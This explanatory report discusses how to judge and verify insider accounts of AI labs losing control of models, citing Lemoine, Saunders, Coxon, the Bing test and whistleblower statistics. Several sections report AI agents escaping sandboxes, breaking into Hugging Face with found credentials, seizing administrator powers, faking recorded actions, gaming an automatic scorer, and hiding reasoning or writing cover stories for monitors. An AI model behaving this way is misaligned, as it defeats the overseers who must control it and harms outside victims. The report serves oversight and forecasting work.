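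An insider who gives up something valuable to speak out, such as company shares, probably believes the story, because a liar with no other motive would usually choose a lie that required less sacrifice. The sacrifice is much weaker evidence that the story is accurate, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. The prospect of a large loss also keeps many truthful people quiet, so it raises an account's likelihood ratio only if it deters false accounts more than true ones.

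An interest in the outcome can bias a witness for or against the company. A witness may be suing the company, work for a competitor or hold its shares. Senator Josh Hawley remarked at the same hearing that the executives who had made rosy predictions to the committee always seemed to have a large financial interest in them. New York's City Council has been considering a proposal to give whistleblowers part of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). That might tempt some people to exaggerate, but it would also encourage people with real evidence to come forward, and whistleblowers would receive nothing if their claims didn't lead to a fine.

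An oath gives a witness a strong reason not to invent facts, because lying to Congress is a federal crime that can bring up to five years in prison. But the crime requires a statement that the speaker knows is false, so it doesn't cover a witness who sincerely misreads a log or predicts a disaster that never comes.

The last sign is whether the witness keeps facts apart from interpretation, even when the facts favor the other side. Conceding such facts makes a witness more believable on the points they don't concede. Hawley read Toner a passage in which Sam Altman described the company's extensive testing and its use of outside experts, and asked whether it was accurate. Toner had left the board after a public conflict with Altman and could easily have said no. She answered that one could accurately describe the company's activities that way, but that the question was how much testing was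 enough.

### Lemoine's transcripts

Blake Lemoine, a Google software engineer, did well on most of these signs and still reached a conclusion that Google and most experts rejected. From late 2021 he tested LaMDA, a Google language model built for conversation, to see whether it would use discriminatory language. He came to believe it was sentient, meaning it had feelings and experiences of its own. In June 2022 The Washington Post published his story, and he posted a long interview with the model online.

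Blake Lemoine had first-hand evidence about Google's LaMDA model because he and a collaborator held the conversations themselves. He published a transcript instead of a summary, and disclosed that he had combined several sessions and edited some of the questions but none of the model's replies. He also put his job at risk by speaking out. Google put him on paid leave in June 2022 and fired him in July, saying that he had broken its confidentiality and data security rules.

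Google said its ethicists and technologists had reviewed Blake Lemoine's concerns and found that the evidence did not support them. Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company fired her in 2021, read a shortened version of Lemoine's document and saw a computer program rather than a person.

Lemoine's transcripts could be real and his conclusion still unsupported, because they were about as likely whether or not LaMDA was sentient, which puts their likelihood ratio close to 1. A sentient LaMDA might well have told Lemoine that it was sentient. But a non-sentient program trained on a huge amount of human writing, and built to keep a conversation going, would probably have produced much the same replies, especially because Lemoine asked leading questions. In one, he told the model he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether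 that was true.

Lemoine told the Post that he had concluded, as a priest, that LaMDA was a person, and had then tried to run experiments to prove it. The transcripts were good evidence for a narrower claim, that LaMDA could talk convincingly as though it had feelings.

An engineer might publish a genuine transcript in which a model describes its plan to escape. The transcript would not by itself show that the lab had lost control, because language models can write about escapes they never attempt, and testers often build scenarios to prompt such writing. The transcript would be much stronger evidence if it came with a record of the model connecting to a machine it was not allowed to reach.

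### Saunders's statement to the Senate

William Saunders, who signed the "right to warn" letter, testified under oath at the same September 2024 hearing as Toner. He had worked at OpenAI for three years, on the team that researched how people could understand and control AI systems, and resigned in February 2024.

His most useful statement was about security. Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, told the senators that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. That is a claim about the past, from someone who had worked inside those controls, and it names one of the models at risk. Hundreds of colleagues were in a position to contradict it, which would make it a reckless thing to invent under oath. (In the hearing transcript he says "employees" where the written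 version has "engineers". The written version is the safer one to rely on.)

Saunders did not say when the weaknesses existed, how they worked or whether anybody had used them. His statement is also about people stealing a model, not a model acting by itself. The testimony should make a forecaster much more confident that OpenAI's security had been lax, but it should hardly change the probability that OpenAI had lost control of a model by September 2024, because a company can have lax security for years without that happening.

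According to Hendrix's transcript, he also told the committee that the weaknesses persisted because OpenAI had a goal of "maintaining research velocity" and was reluctant to adopt more secure systems that would slow researchers down. This is his interpretation of his employers' motives, and he was well placed to form it, but a manager who made those decisions might honestly describe them differently.

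The oath gave the senators no extra reason to trust his forecasts, though experts who work with a technology every day may well forecast it better than outsiders do. Asked when AI might match people, he said that while at OpenAI he had thought there was at least a 10% chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years, and that it would probably take longer. He added that many people inside the company talked about similar things. His forecast would also be hard to prove wrong, because he thought the most likely outcome was that nothing catastrophic would happen by 2027.

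### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry, and by the next day more than 100 million people had seen his posts. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. He wrote of the two companies he had worked for that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

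He knew much less about Anthropic than some of the coverage suggests. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) refers to what he saw in three years at the lab, but the article says that the three years cover both companies. Mills (2026), who interviewed him the day after he resigned, reports in *Scoop* that he had been at Anthropic for only four months. Pretraining researchers also don't usually watch models being tested as agents, and the escapes of 2026 took place during those tests.

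His public statements mix things he had seen with things he expected:

| Statement | Kind | Bearing on whether a company has already lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Models know when they are being tested, and this is a daily fact of working with them | Observation | Slight, since companies had already published similar findings |
| He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors | Observation | Slightly against, though he might not have known |
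| The danger was evident in the summer's cyber incidents | Interpretation of public events | None, because the companies had already disclosed them |
| Companies under pressure to race have to cut corners | Expectation about behaviour | Almost none |
| On the current path, humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI | Forecast | None |

For a forecaster, his most informative statement is that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. A witness who wanted to damage the company would have left it out, and one who was exaggerating would probably have offered an example, so it makes the rest of his account more credible. It also means that his resignation is poor evidence of any particular incident at Anthropic. He said he was worried about what competition would lead companies to do later.

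He was similarly measured about the companies' motives. He called their safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under but, as Stanciuc points out, not fake. He said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they think a competitor will move faster if they stop. He also told Mills that his colleagues' fears about OpenAI and China sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia."

His financial interests mostly support the view that he is sincere. Anthropic's shares start to vest after six months, and he left after four, so he kept none. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This answers the objection that warnings of doom are a way to make AI products sound powerful, at least for Anthropic. But he still holds shares in OpenAI, which was also preparing to go public. He could gain if frightening predictions raise AI valuations,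 or lose if they lead to the regulation he wants. His statement also accuses OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, which makes a plan to profit from it seem unlikely.

Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon, according to Fortune. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, the research on making AI systems do what their developers intend. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. According to Stanciuc, he also wrote that Anthropic was doing its best but still had no plan for aligning superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human.

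Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is better evidence than either man's forecast. It describes the present, he runs the work in question, and he had no obvious reason to say something so unflattering about his own employer if it were false. The agreement between the forecasts is weaker evidence than it appears, because the two men worked at the same company, where staff read the same research and hear the same arguments, so their views are not independent. They were also estimating different things. Hubinger gave a probability of extinction within ten years, while Coxon's forecast to the City Council predicted a loss of control and gave no deadline.

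Coxon's testimony to the Council on 5 October added little new evidence. He appeared at the request of Council speaker Julie Menin, who had urged AI whistleblowers to testify while the Council considered a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). ABC News reported that other people who had recently left Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also described a reckless culture. The number of alarmed witnesses, like the number of people who signed the 2024 letter, is a poor guide to opinion inside the companies.

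The same test should apply to the companies' representatives. They told the Council that they were focused on safety and that their systems were already improving people's lives. A representative would say this whether or not the company had lost control of a model, so the assurances have a likelihood ratio of about 1. When Menin asked them to quantify the risk of a catastrophe, Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of those was acceptable. Menin called this answer "flippant at best". BKReader's *AI Could 'End in Human Extinction'* reported that Shane Cahill of Meta did not have a precise framework for quantifying the risk to hand.

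Other critics reject the whole idea, as Donald Trump did when he called fears about AI a "hoax" less than a month before the hearing. That remark and the charge of marketing are objections to Coxon's predictions, and neither identifies a factual mistake in what he said he had seen. Events, rather than his credibility as a witness, will test those predictions.

### How often insider reports prove right

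Other industries have collected data on insider reports for decades, and the largest collections come from company hotlines. NAVEX, a US firm that runs hotlines for thousands of organisations, publishes the share of reports that companies substantiate, meaning their investigation confirmed at least part of the allegation. In 2023, the median organisation substantiated 45% of its reports.

A 45% substantiation rate is the probability that a claim is true once someone has reported it, so it can't be used as a likelihood ratio. Converting it to one requires the probability that the claim was true before the report. If that was 5%, the ratio is about 16, and if it was 1%, the ratio is about 81. The hotline figures don't include this starting probability, so they can show that insider reports are often right, but not how much a report should change anyone's mind. More than half of the reports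 are also about personnel matters, such as how a manager treated somebody, and the accused company usually decides whether they are true.

Government whistleblower programmes give very different figures because they filter tips differently. The SEC received more than 24,000 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and paid awards to 47 people. The ratio of awards to tips understates how many tips have merit, because an award requires a successful case with penalties above $1 million and often comes years after the tip. Whistleblowers can also sue companies that defraud the government and keep part of the money recovered. The Justice Department has said that it joins fewer than a quarter of these suits, though it may decline to join a suit over a true allegation because the sum is small or the proof is thin.

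Careful screening can identify credible disclosures. The Office of Special Counsel, for example, takes disclosures from federal employees and orders agencies to investigate only the small share it considers substantially likely to be true. In most years the agencies have at least partly confirmed the majority of these, even though they were investigating themselves.

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, analyzes NAVEX records of more than a million internal reports from roughly a thousand US listed companies. An increase of one standard deviation in reports was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% lower settlements over the next three years. This suggests that the reports contained information managers could use, though well-run companies may simply encourage staff to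 report and also get sued less.

*Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* (2020) reported that managers were about 48% more likely to substantiate second-hand reports than first-hand ones. This suggests that a second-hand account of a model's escape is worth investigating, even if it is weak evidence by itself. A likely explanation for the difference is that many first-hand reports are complaints about how the reporter was treated, which are hard to prove and come from someone with a stake in the result. People may pass on what they heard about someone else's fraud only when it seems serious. So the result doesn't show that second-hand accounts are more reliable than first-hand accounts of the same event.

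NAVEX's figures show that companies substantiate reports from named people more often than anonymous reports. Named reporters may be more careful, but investigators can also ask them for more information more easily, which probably explains some of the gap.

Rewards seem to do less harm than critics fear. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. The study found no sign that the rewards led to more frivolous suits. Of the named employees, 82% lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities changed significantly.

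These data help estimate one half of the likelihood ratio, the chance that an insider speaks up when the event is real. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners analysed 1,921 cases in *Occupational Fraud 2024* and found that tips exposed 43% of them. About half of the tips came from employees, so employee tips exposed roughly 22% of the frauds. Dyck and colleagues put the employee share at 17% across all industries. Both figures are below the 30% in the worked example, and because both count only frauds that somebody eventually discovered, the true chance that an insider speaks up is probably lower still. Neither study gives the number that matters most, which is how often employees report a fraud that never happened.

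### Why these figures may not carry over to AI

Fraud investigators usually have invoices, a rule that somebody may have broken, and a suspect to question. In a suspected escape, the model may have altered the logs, experts define "loss of control" in different ways, and it's possible that nobody at the company did anything wrong. Investigators might disagree about whether to substantiate an engineer's report even if every fact in it is correct.

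AI companies also run tests that are supposed to look like disasters, so an employee who reads a transcript of a model stealing passwords is often looking at a test. Unless they know how it was set up, they can mistake it for a real incident. The fraud data has no close equivalent to this mistake, because a hospital employee who sees a forged bill is rarely looking at a drill.

The error rate for hotline reports about rude managers is a poor guide to how often AI safety staff are wrong when they report a loss of control. Safety staff could be wrong more often, because many of them already expected AI systems to escape human control when they joined and may be quick to see an escape in ambiguous evidence. They could also be wrong less often, because they are experts who understand what they are reading, and those who have spoken publicly have often given up a lot of money to do it.

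The record within AI is too short to show when insiders should be believed. Documents confirmed Daniel Kokotajlo's account of OpenAI's exit agreements, and Microsoft first denied and then confirmed his claim about its Bing tests. The July 2026 break-in bore out two OpenAI employees' warning that the company was not monitoring its models properly. Lemoine's conclusion did not hold up, and the anonymous accounts of uncontainable models that Axios published in November remain unconfirmed. Reporters also go back and write about the warnings that proved right, so a list of famous cases will make insiders look more accurate than they are.

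A forecaster can express this uncertainty as a range. If they start from a probability of 5% and assume only that a detailed first-hand account has a likelihood ratio between 5 and 50, the probability afterwards could be anywhere from 21% to 72%. Better guesses about the witness's character won't narrow that range much, but a dated log or a second witness who saw the event independently could.

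## How an insider's account can be checked

Suppose an engineer says that an agent reached the internet from its sandbox on 12 March and that the staff on call shut it down. An investigator could check four things: whether the agent was running that day, whether it connected to the internet, whether anyone had authorised the connection, and whether staff intervened. The engineer is most likely to be wrong about the authorisation. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the July 2026 break-in that some of its test runs had no internet access, while others allowed limited browsing through a controlled route. Someone who saw the traffic without knowing the run's settings could mistake permitted browsing for an escape, and an investigator could find the mistake by checking those settings.

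### Eight kinds of evidence

The table lists what could support or undermine the engineer's account. Its last column covers the United States, where the law on taking company records is unsettled.

| Evidence | Who holds it | Who or what could alter or delete it | May a whistleblower take or show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | The company, sometimes also its cloud provider | Administrators, routine deletion, or a model that gains administrator powers | Taking them usually breaks company rules. Telling an official that they exist is safer |
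| Model transcripts | The company's research staff | Administrators, or a model that fakes its own actions | These are the riskiest to take, because they can reveal trade secrets |
| Incident tickets | The company's security team | Staff who can edit tickets, though edits often leave a history | Taking them usually breaks company rules, but a date or ticket number may be enough for an investigator |
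| Internal messages | The company, with copies in each recipient's account | Administrators and automatic deletion | Taking them usually breaks company rules, even if the whistleblower wrote them |
| A victim's records | The victim | The victim, or an intruder who controls its systems | There is no need, because the victim can show its own records |
| A second independent witness | The witness | Time, and conversations with other witnesses | The whistleblower can give an official the witness's name |
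| The company's reply | The public | The company can revise it, but old copies usually survive | Yes |
| An outside investigation | The investigators | The company, if it chooses the records or can redact the report | Talking to private investigators usually requires the company's permission. Talking to the government often doesn't |

Logs, the records that software writes as it runs, are usually the best evidence of an escape because they exist whether or not anybody noticed it. They can show, for example, which machine connected to which, and when. But a model that gains enough access may be able to edit them. By the time OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator powers over the system that hosted it. Wijk and colleagues never saw an agent succeed in deleting a message and thought it unlikely that agents had changed the board's contents, but they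 couldn't rule it out.

People can also destroy evidence while cleaning up. When OpenAI took its compromised server offline on 5 July, it preserved the server's storage. Later that month it wiped and rebuilt other compromised machines. If the engineer's company wiped machines in March without copying their storage first, the best proof of the escape may no longer exist.

Transcripts record what a model wrote, often including its reasoning, and which commands it ran. They are better than logs at showing why a model did something, but much harder to publish. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues print only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning, so they had to paraphrase others. A company that limits what its invited investigators can publish is unlikely to accept that a whistleblower's leaked transcript contains no trade secrets.

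Staff open an incident ticket when they respond to an alarm. The ticket records what they believed at the time, which may be wrong. If they close it with "test activity, no action needed", which is roughly how OpenAI's responders treated the port sweep of 27 June, the ticket could seem to refute an insider's account when it only records a bad decision.

Internal messages show who knew what, and they're harder to erase completely because several people have copies. US law generally requires a company to preserve relevant evidence once it expects a lawsuit, and destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a serious crime. But if nobody outside the company knows about the March escape, it may have no reason to expect a lawsuit or an investigation.

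Whether an employee may copy any of this depends partly on who will see it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't protect someone who shows the secret to a journalist or breaks into a system to get it. It might not help the engineer if the escape broke no law. In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance*, a 2008 discrimination case, a federal appeals court ruled against the employee after weighing how she had obtained confidential documents, whom she gave them to, and whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking company policy.

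An engineer's safest course is often to leave the records where they are and tell an official exactly what to ask for. A server name and a date might be enough.

### The Bing test in India

One of the few specific claims by an AI insider that a company first denied and later confirmed is about Microsoft's Bing search engine. Daniel Kokotajlo made it in June 2024 in a New York Times article that the NZ Herald reprinted. He said that in 2022 Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. The two companies' joint safety board was supposed to review new models before public release, but Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained its approval. He also said that the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to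 stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

"He was told" makes this account partly second-hand. Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, also firmly denied that the India tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. But Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, reported after an investigation by The New Yorker that Microsoft had confirmed testing GPT-4 on Bing in India. Shaw's statement could have been an honest mistake, since a spokesperson depends on what colleagues say.

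Kokotajlo's claim could be checked mainly because it was specific. He named a product, a country, a year and a model, so whether GPT-4 was in the test was a yes-or-no question that Microsoft could not answer with a general remark about taking safety seriously.

The test also left public traces, because ordinary people had used the chatbot. Willison (2023), in *Items tagged bing*, pointed to a thread on Microsoft's own forum dated 23 November 2022, in which a user in India complained about a rude new Bing chat mode that had called itself "perfect and superior". Fortune (2023) also reported that users in India appeared to have used the chatbot months before its public launch. These traces show that Kokotajlo was right about the existence of a test, but not that he had inside knowledge, because he could have read them himself.

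They could not show which model the test used. When the Indian tests came to light in 2023, Microsoft's statement referred to "earlier models", according to Semafor. An earlier model might have been just as rude. Only people with access to one of the two companies could say which model it was, or whether the safety board had approved the test.

Several people knew of the test, and they had learned of it in different ways. According to Madhyamam, OpenAI had advised against it. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, the former OpenAI researcher who signed the 2024 letter, said the episode had been "kind of completely ignored". As Madhyamam describes it, Microsoft's confirmation covers the model but not the missing approval, so the claim that approval was missing still depends on people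 from OpenAI and the safety board's records.

Kokotajlo's claim was much easier to check than the engineer's would be, because users in India had complained about the model. A model that escapes inside a company's own test environment has no outside users to report it. Even so, Microsoft denied Kokotajlo's claim at first.

### Tens of thousands of incidents

The anonymous sources made a larger but less detailed claim when they told Mills in September 2026 about tens of thousands of incidents. They counted any case in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Their examples included escaping sandboxes, hijacking websites, creating message boards and trying to bypass monitors. Some incidents happened in the real world and others in internal tests, including tests in which staff were trying to make the model misbehave. Most were not known to have caused real-world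 harm.

Nobody outside the companies could reproduce this count, because the sources gave no rule for deciding what counts as one incident. The published figures show how much depends on that rule. Anthropic's 1.5% rate of escape attempts for Opus 5.5 comes only from adversarial tests, which left the model no other way to finish the task. Mills's sources said that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. Suppose a company carries out 300,000. Only the 1.5% in this table is a published figure, and the other shares are made up for illustration:

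| What counts as an incident | Assumption | Number in 300,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| A successful escape | One run in ten is an adversarial test, 1.5% of those lead to an attempt, and a tenth of attempts succeed | 45 |
| An attempted escape | One run in ten is an adversarial test, and 1.5% of those lead to an attempt | 450 |
| An attempted escape | Every run is an adversarial test, and 1.5% lead to an attempt | 4,500 |
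| Any step that an evaluator would find problematic | 10% of all runs include one | 30,000 |

The same company could truthfully report 45 incidents or 30,000, depending on what it counts as an incident. If 1.5% of adversarial runs produce an escape attempt, a company would need more than 1.3 million runs to record 20,000 attempts. So unless the companies run far more of these tests than Mills's sources suggested, most of the tens of thousands of incidents are probably milder than escape attempts.

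The number of incidents also depends on what counts as one. The Hugging Face break-in could be one incident, or about 700 if each participating agent counts separately. Counting every message and file the agents posted to their board would give more than 70,000 from this episode alone. Much smaller counts from elsewhere, such as the 44 incidents METR documented in May, don't contradict Mills's sources, because they measure something different.

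A forecaster should therefore learn little from the total. The report's more useful claim is that many incidents were not yet public, including some in the real world. Outsiders can partly check that claim by waiting, because real-world incidents have victims. In the days before the story, OpenAI and outside researchers had disclosed several real-world incidents, including a breach of an Australian government website and a leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users.

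### Two dozen sources on uncontrollable models

In November, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who were "familiar with the internal debates" at Anthropic and OpenAI. That many sources are strong evidence that the debates took place, since they had presumably heard or joined them, but weaker evidence that unreleased models had proved difficult or impossible to control in tests. Perhaps only a few of the sources had seen the tests. If the rest heard about the results in the same meetings, there might be only three or four independent sources for the claim about the tests.

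"Difficult" and "impossible" are also different claims, because a company could find a model difficult to contain and still contain it every time. One researcher whom Mills quotes was predicting what would happen if models became smarter than people, and no log from November could confirm that prediction.

The sources made one checkable claim, that the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. An investigator could test this by comparing what a model wrote with what it did. But only the companies have transcripts of unreleased models, and outsiders can't run the tests unless the company releases the model, which some of its staff think it should never do.

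The companies' replies don't settle the matter. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In these replies, neither spokesperson denied that the models are hard to control or confirmed that any test went wrong. A general accusation is easy to answer in general terms, whereas Shaw's denial about Bing was specific enough to check, and it turned out to be wrong.

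Anonymous sources often have to choose between protecting themselves and giving readers something to check. Mills's sources could have made their claims easier to check by giving a model's internal name, a test and a month, but they may have had a good reason not to. If only six people saw a particular test, a story that described it would let the company narrow its search for the source to those six.

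### How the Hugging Face break-in came to light

Hugging Face itself, rather than a whistleblower, revealed the break-in to its systems in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company had detected the intrusion itself and reconstructed it from a log of more than 17,000 events. AI agents had got out of OpenAI's test environment and into Hugging Face's systems by combining software flaws with credentials they found online. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but not which model ran it or who had started it.

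OpenAI apparently didn't know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alarm at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in its research systems, but at first nobody saw a connection with the intrusion.

The two companies made the connection on 20 July, when they compared records. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response to the attack. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the network name of one of OpenAI's servers. Each company had collected its evidence without the other, so the records corroborate each other and are very unlikely to match by coincidence.

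OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible for the breach of Hugging Face's systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out that this came five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Three days after the announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that other AI executives were demanding more details, that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions.

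### What outside investigators established

The METR and Redwood researchers who went to OpenAI did work that no single insider could have done. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board between 8 and 13 July and found that roughly 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were running an internal research model, and the rest were running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

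They also tested whether OpenAI had given them nearly all the relevant transcripts. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The transcripts had gaps, partly because resets of the agents' computing environments had wiped recent activity. A whistleblower with a handful of transcripts could not have made this check.

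Wijk and colleagues' findings also differed from OpenAI's first account of what the agents were after. OpenAI said in July that the models were fixed on finding solutions to their test and went to Hugging Face to get them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seemed to be mainly looking for clues about how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. OpenAI had no obvious reason to get this wrong on purpose, and it was describing a huge volume of activity within days of discovering it.

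The investigators also made mistakes. On their first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196 that matched a simpler search for agents that had used the board, and they revised their report substantially. They learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent. A reporter who received a few leaked transcripts from an insider could make the same errors and would have nobody at the company to ask.

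Their report has limits. OpenAI and the investigators agreed in advance on seven questions, which left out whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into OpenAI's own systems, and how well the company had responded. The investigators did not check OpenAI's separate technical report. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at roughly $400,000. They wrote that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected some of their drafting choices.

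The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The investigators noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. METR has said that a full investigation of an incident like this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. The investigators had six days on site.

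### What one witness could have added

Before 20 July, an honest insider probably could not have told anyone that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, because as far as OpenAI's report shows, nobody at OpenAI had made the connection. A reporter who heard from both the team that saw the message board in May and the security staff who found the compromised server in July would have had good reason to worry about OpenAI's controls, but could not have known that another company was involved.

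After the announcement, a witness with one transcript would have had a tiny part of the evidence, even though many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). That transcript might also have been one of the roughly 7% in which agents had faked some of the recorded actions.

An insider could have answered some questions that the investigators left out, such as who decided on 27 June that the run could continue, whether anybody argued, and what the May team told its managers. The answers aren't in the agents' transcripts, but the people involved could provide them, and investigators could check their memories against tickets and messages from those weeks.

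### Whether only the company can verify an account

One could reasonably object that an insider's account remains an allegation until the company agrees with it. Microsoft's confirmation settled which model was in the Indian test. OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers, and it chose the records that Wijk and colleagues saw.

Victims of an attack may be the outsiders best placed to check an insider's account. Hugging Face's evidence included the name of an OpenAI server, so its investigators might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI without the company's help. If a company stayed silent, an insider could speed this up by telling the victim where to look, but SB 53 would not protect that insider because it doesn't cover disclosures to victims. This check is also unavailable if the model never leaves the company's own machines, since there is no outside victim to tell.

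Regulators can demand records that a company would rather not hand over, as California did before it sued OpenAI, but they need to know what to ask for. A witness with no documents can be most useful here, by telling them which records to request. A request for the logs of one server on 12 March is hard to misunderstand, whereas a request for everything about loss of control invites a long argument about definitions. The company may still answer that it deleted those logs in the normal course of business, and that may be true.

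Several witnesses can sometimes establish that an event happened even if the company refuses to cooperate. An investigator could separately interview the engineer, the person on call that night and the manager who received the report. If they gave the same date and server, and each described a part that the others had not seen, an honest mistake would become unlikely. In the earlier worked example, the engineer's account raised the probability of a loss of control to 61%. A second, independent witness whose account had a likelihood ratio of only 10 would raise it to 94%. This calculation fails if the witnesses share a source of error, such as a faulty alarm that they all trusted.

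An insider's account is hardest to check when the escape harmed nobody, only one small team saw it, and the logs are gone. If only one engineer on that team is willing to talk, outsiders can do little more than judge that engineer's credibility. The company could even appear to refute the account by publishing genuine logs from a different machine, and only the colleagues who had decided not to speak could point out the switch.

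## How long an account takes to reach the public

The disclosure lag is the time between an incident and the day the public can learn of it. Before outsiders can read about the agent that reached the internet on 12 March, somebody has to notice the escape, and an insider has to hear of it, decide to speak, take advice and choose whom to tell. Then a journalist or official has to check the account and publish it. Some of these steps can take anywhere from an afternoon to several years, so an investigator might confirm every detail of the engineer's story only after the forecasting question has closed.

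### From the incident to the decision to speak

The agent behind the Hugging Face attack had been free for a week before OpenAI noticed, according to a Reuters report summarised in *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026). Better monitoring would shorten that delay, but staff can also notice something without treating it as an incident. When OpenAI's agents filled a dormant wiki with posts, the company classified the behaviour as research, not security, SiliconANGLE reported. OpenAI usually saved such research findings for its technical publications. It handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident and disclosed it the next day.

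On 16 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from October 2025 (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). That one took about 11 months to become public, though it isn't clear how much of that time passed before anyone at OpenAI noticed it. The company now aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, especially those involving other companies, will take longer. Any employee can flag a case and can appeal to senior leadership if overruled. If OpenAI meets these targets, whistleblowers will have less to reveal, but the targets won't help with cases that nobody flags.

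Legal deadlines do little to shorten the public's wait. SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, also requires reports to authorities, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to people, property or the environment. The wiki posts fit none of the code's categories cleanly, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes.

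An insider may hear of an incident within minutes if they were on call, or months later if the company tells only the people who need to know. Deciding to speak can then take years, because staff worry about money and job security. Insiders often decide sooner if they leave the company or if a later event makes what they know newsworthy. Some OpenAI staff had complained internally about security before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. AsiaOne reported their complaints about four years later, in November 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device planted in an executive conference room.

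The e-mails from the two employees who warned OpenAI's executives about monitoring also became public only after an incident. They came out on 29 September 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the employees as saying that executives had told them the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time. Before the attack, this was an internal disagreement about a schedule. When a model escapes, harms nobody and goes back in its sandbox, witnesses have no such event to prompt them to come forward.

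### Taking advice, choosing a channel and publishing

An engineer who knows trade secrets would be wise to see a lawyer before speaking out. Finding one who understands both AI and whistleblower law might take weeks, and unclear laws make the advice slower and more cautious. For example, an engineer unsure whether they are a "covered employee" under SB 53 may need a legal opinion on that before doing anything else.

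The choice of channel probably makes more difference. Jacob Coxon posted his statement on X himself, so he didn't have to wait for a publisher. Reporting internally can take much longer, because the employee has to give the company time to respond and then decide whether the response is adequate. Under the EU directive, someone who goes to an authority may have to wait three months before the law protects them for going public.

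A journalist will usually want a second source and a reply from the company. This can take days if the company confirms the story and far longer if it denies it, as happened with Kokotajlo's claim about the Bing test in India. He made that claim about 18 months after a user complained publicly about the chatbot.

### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

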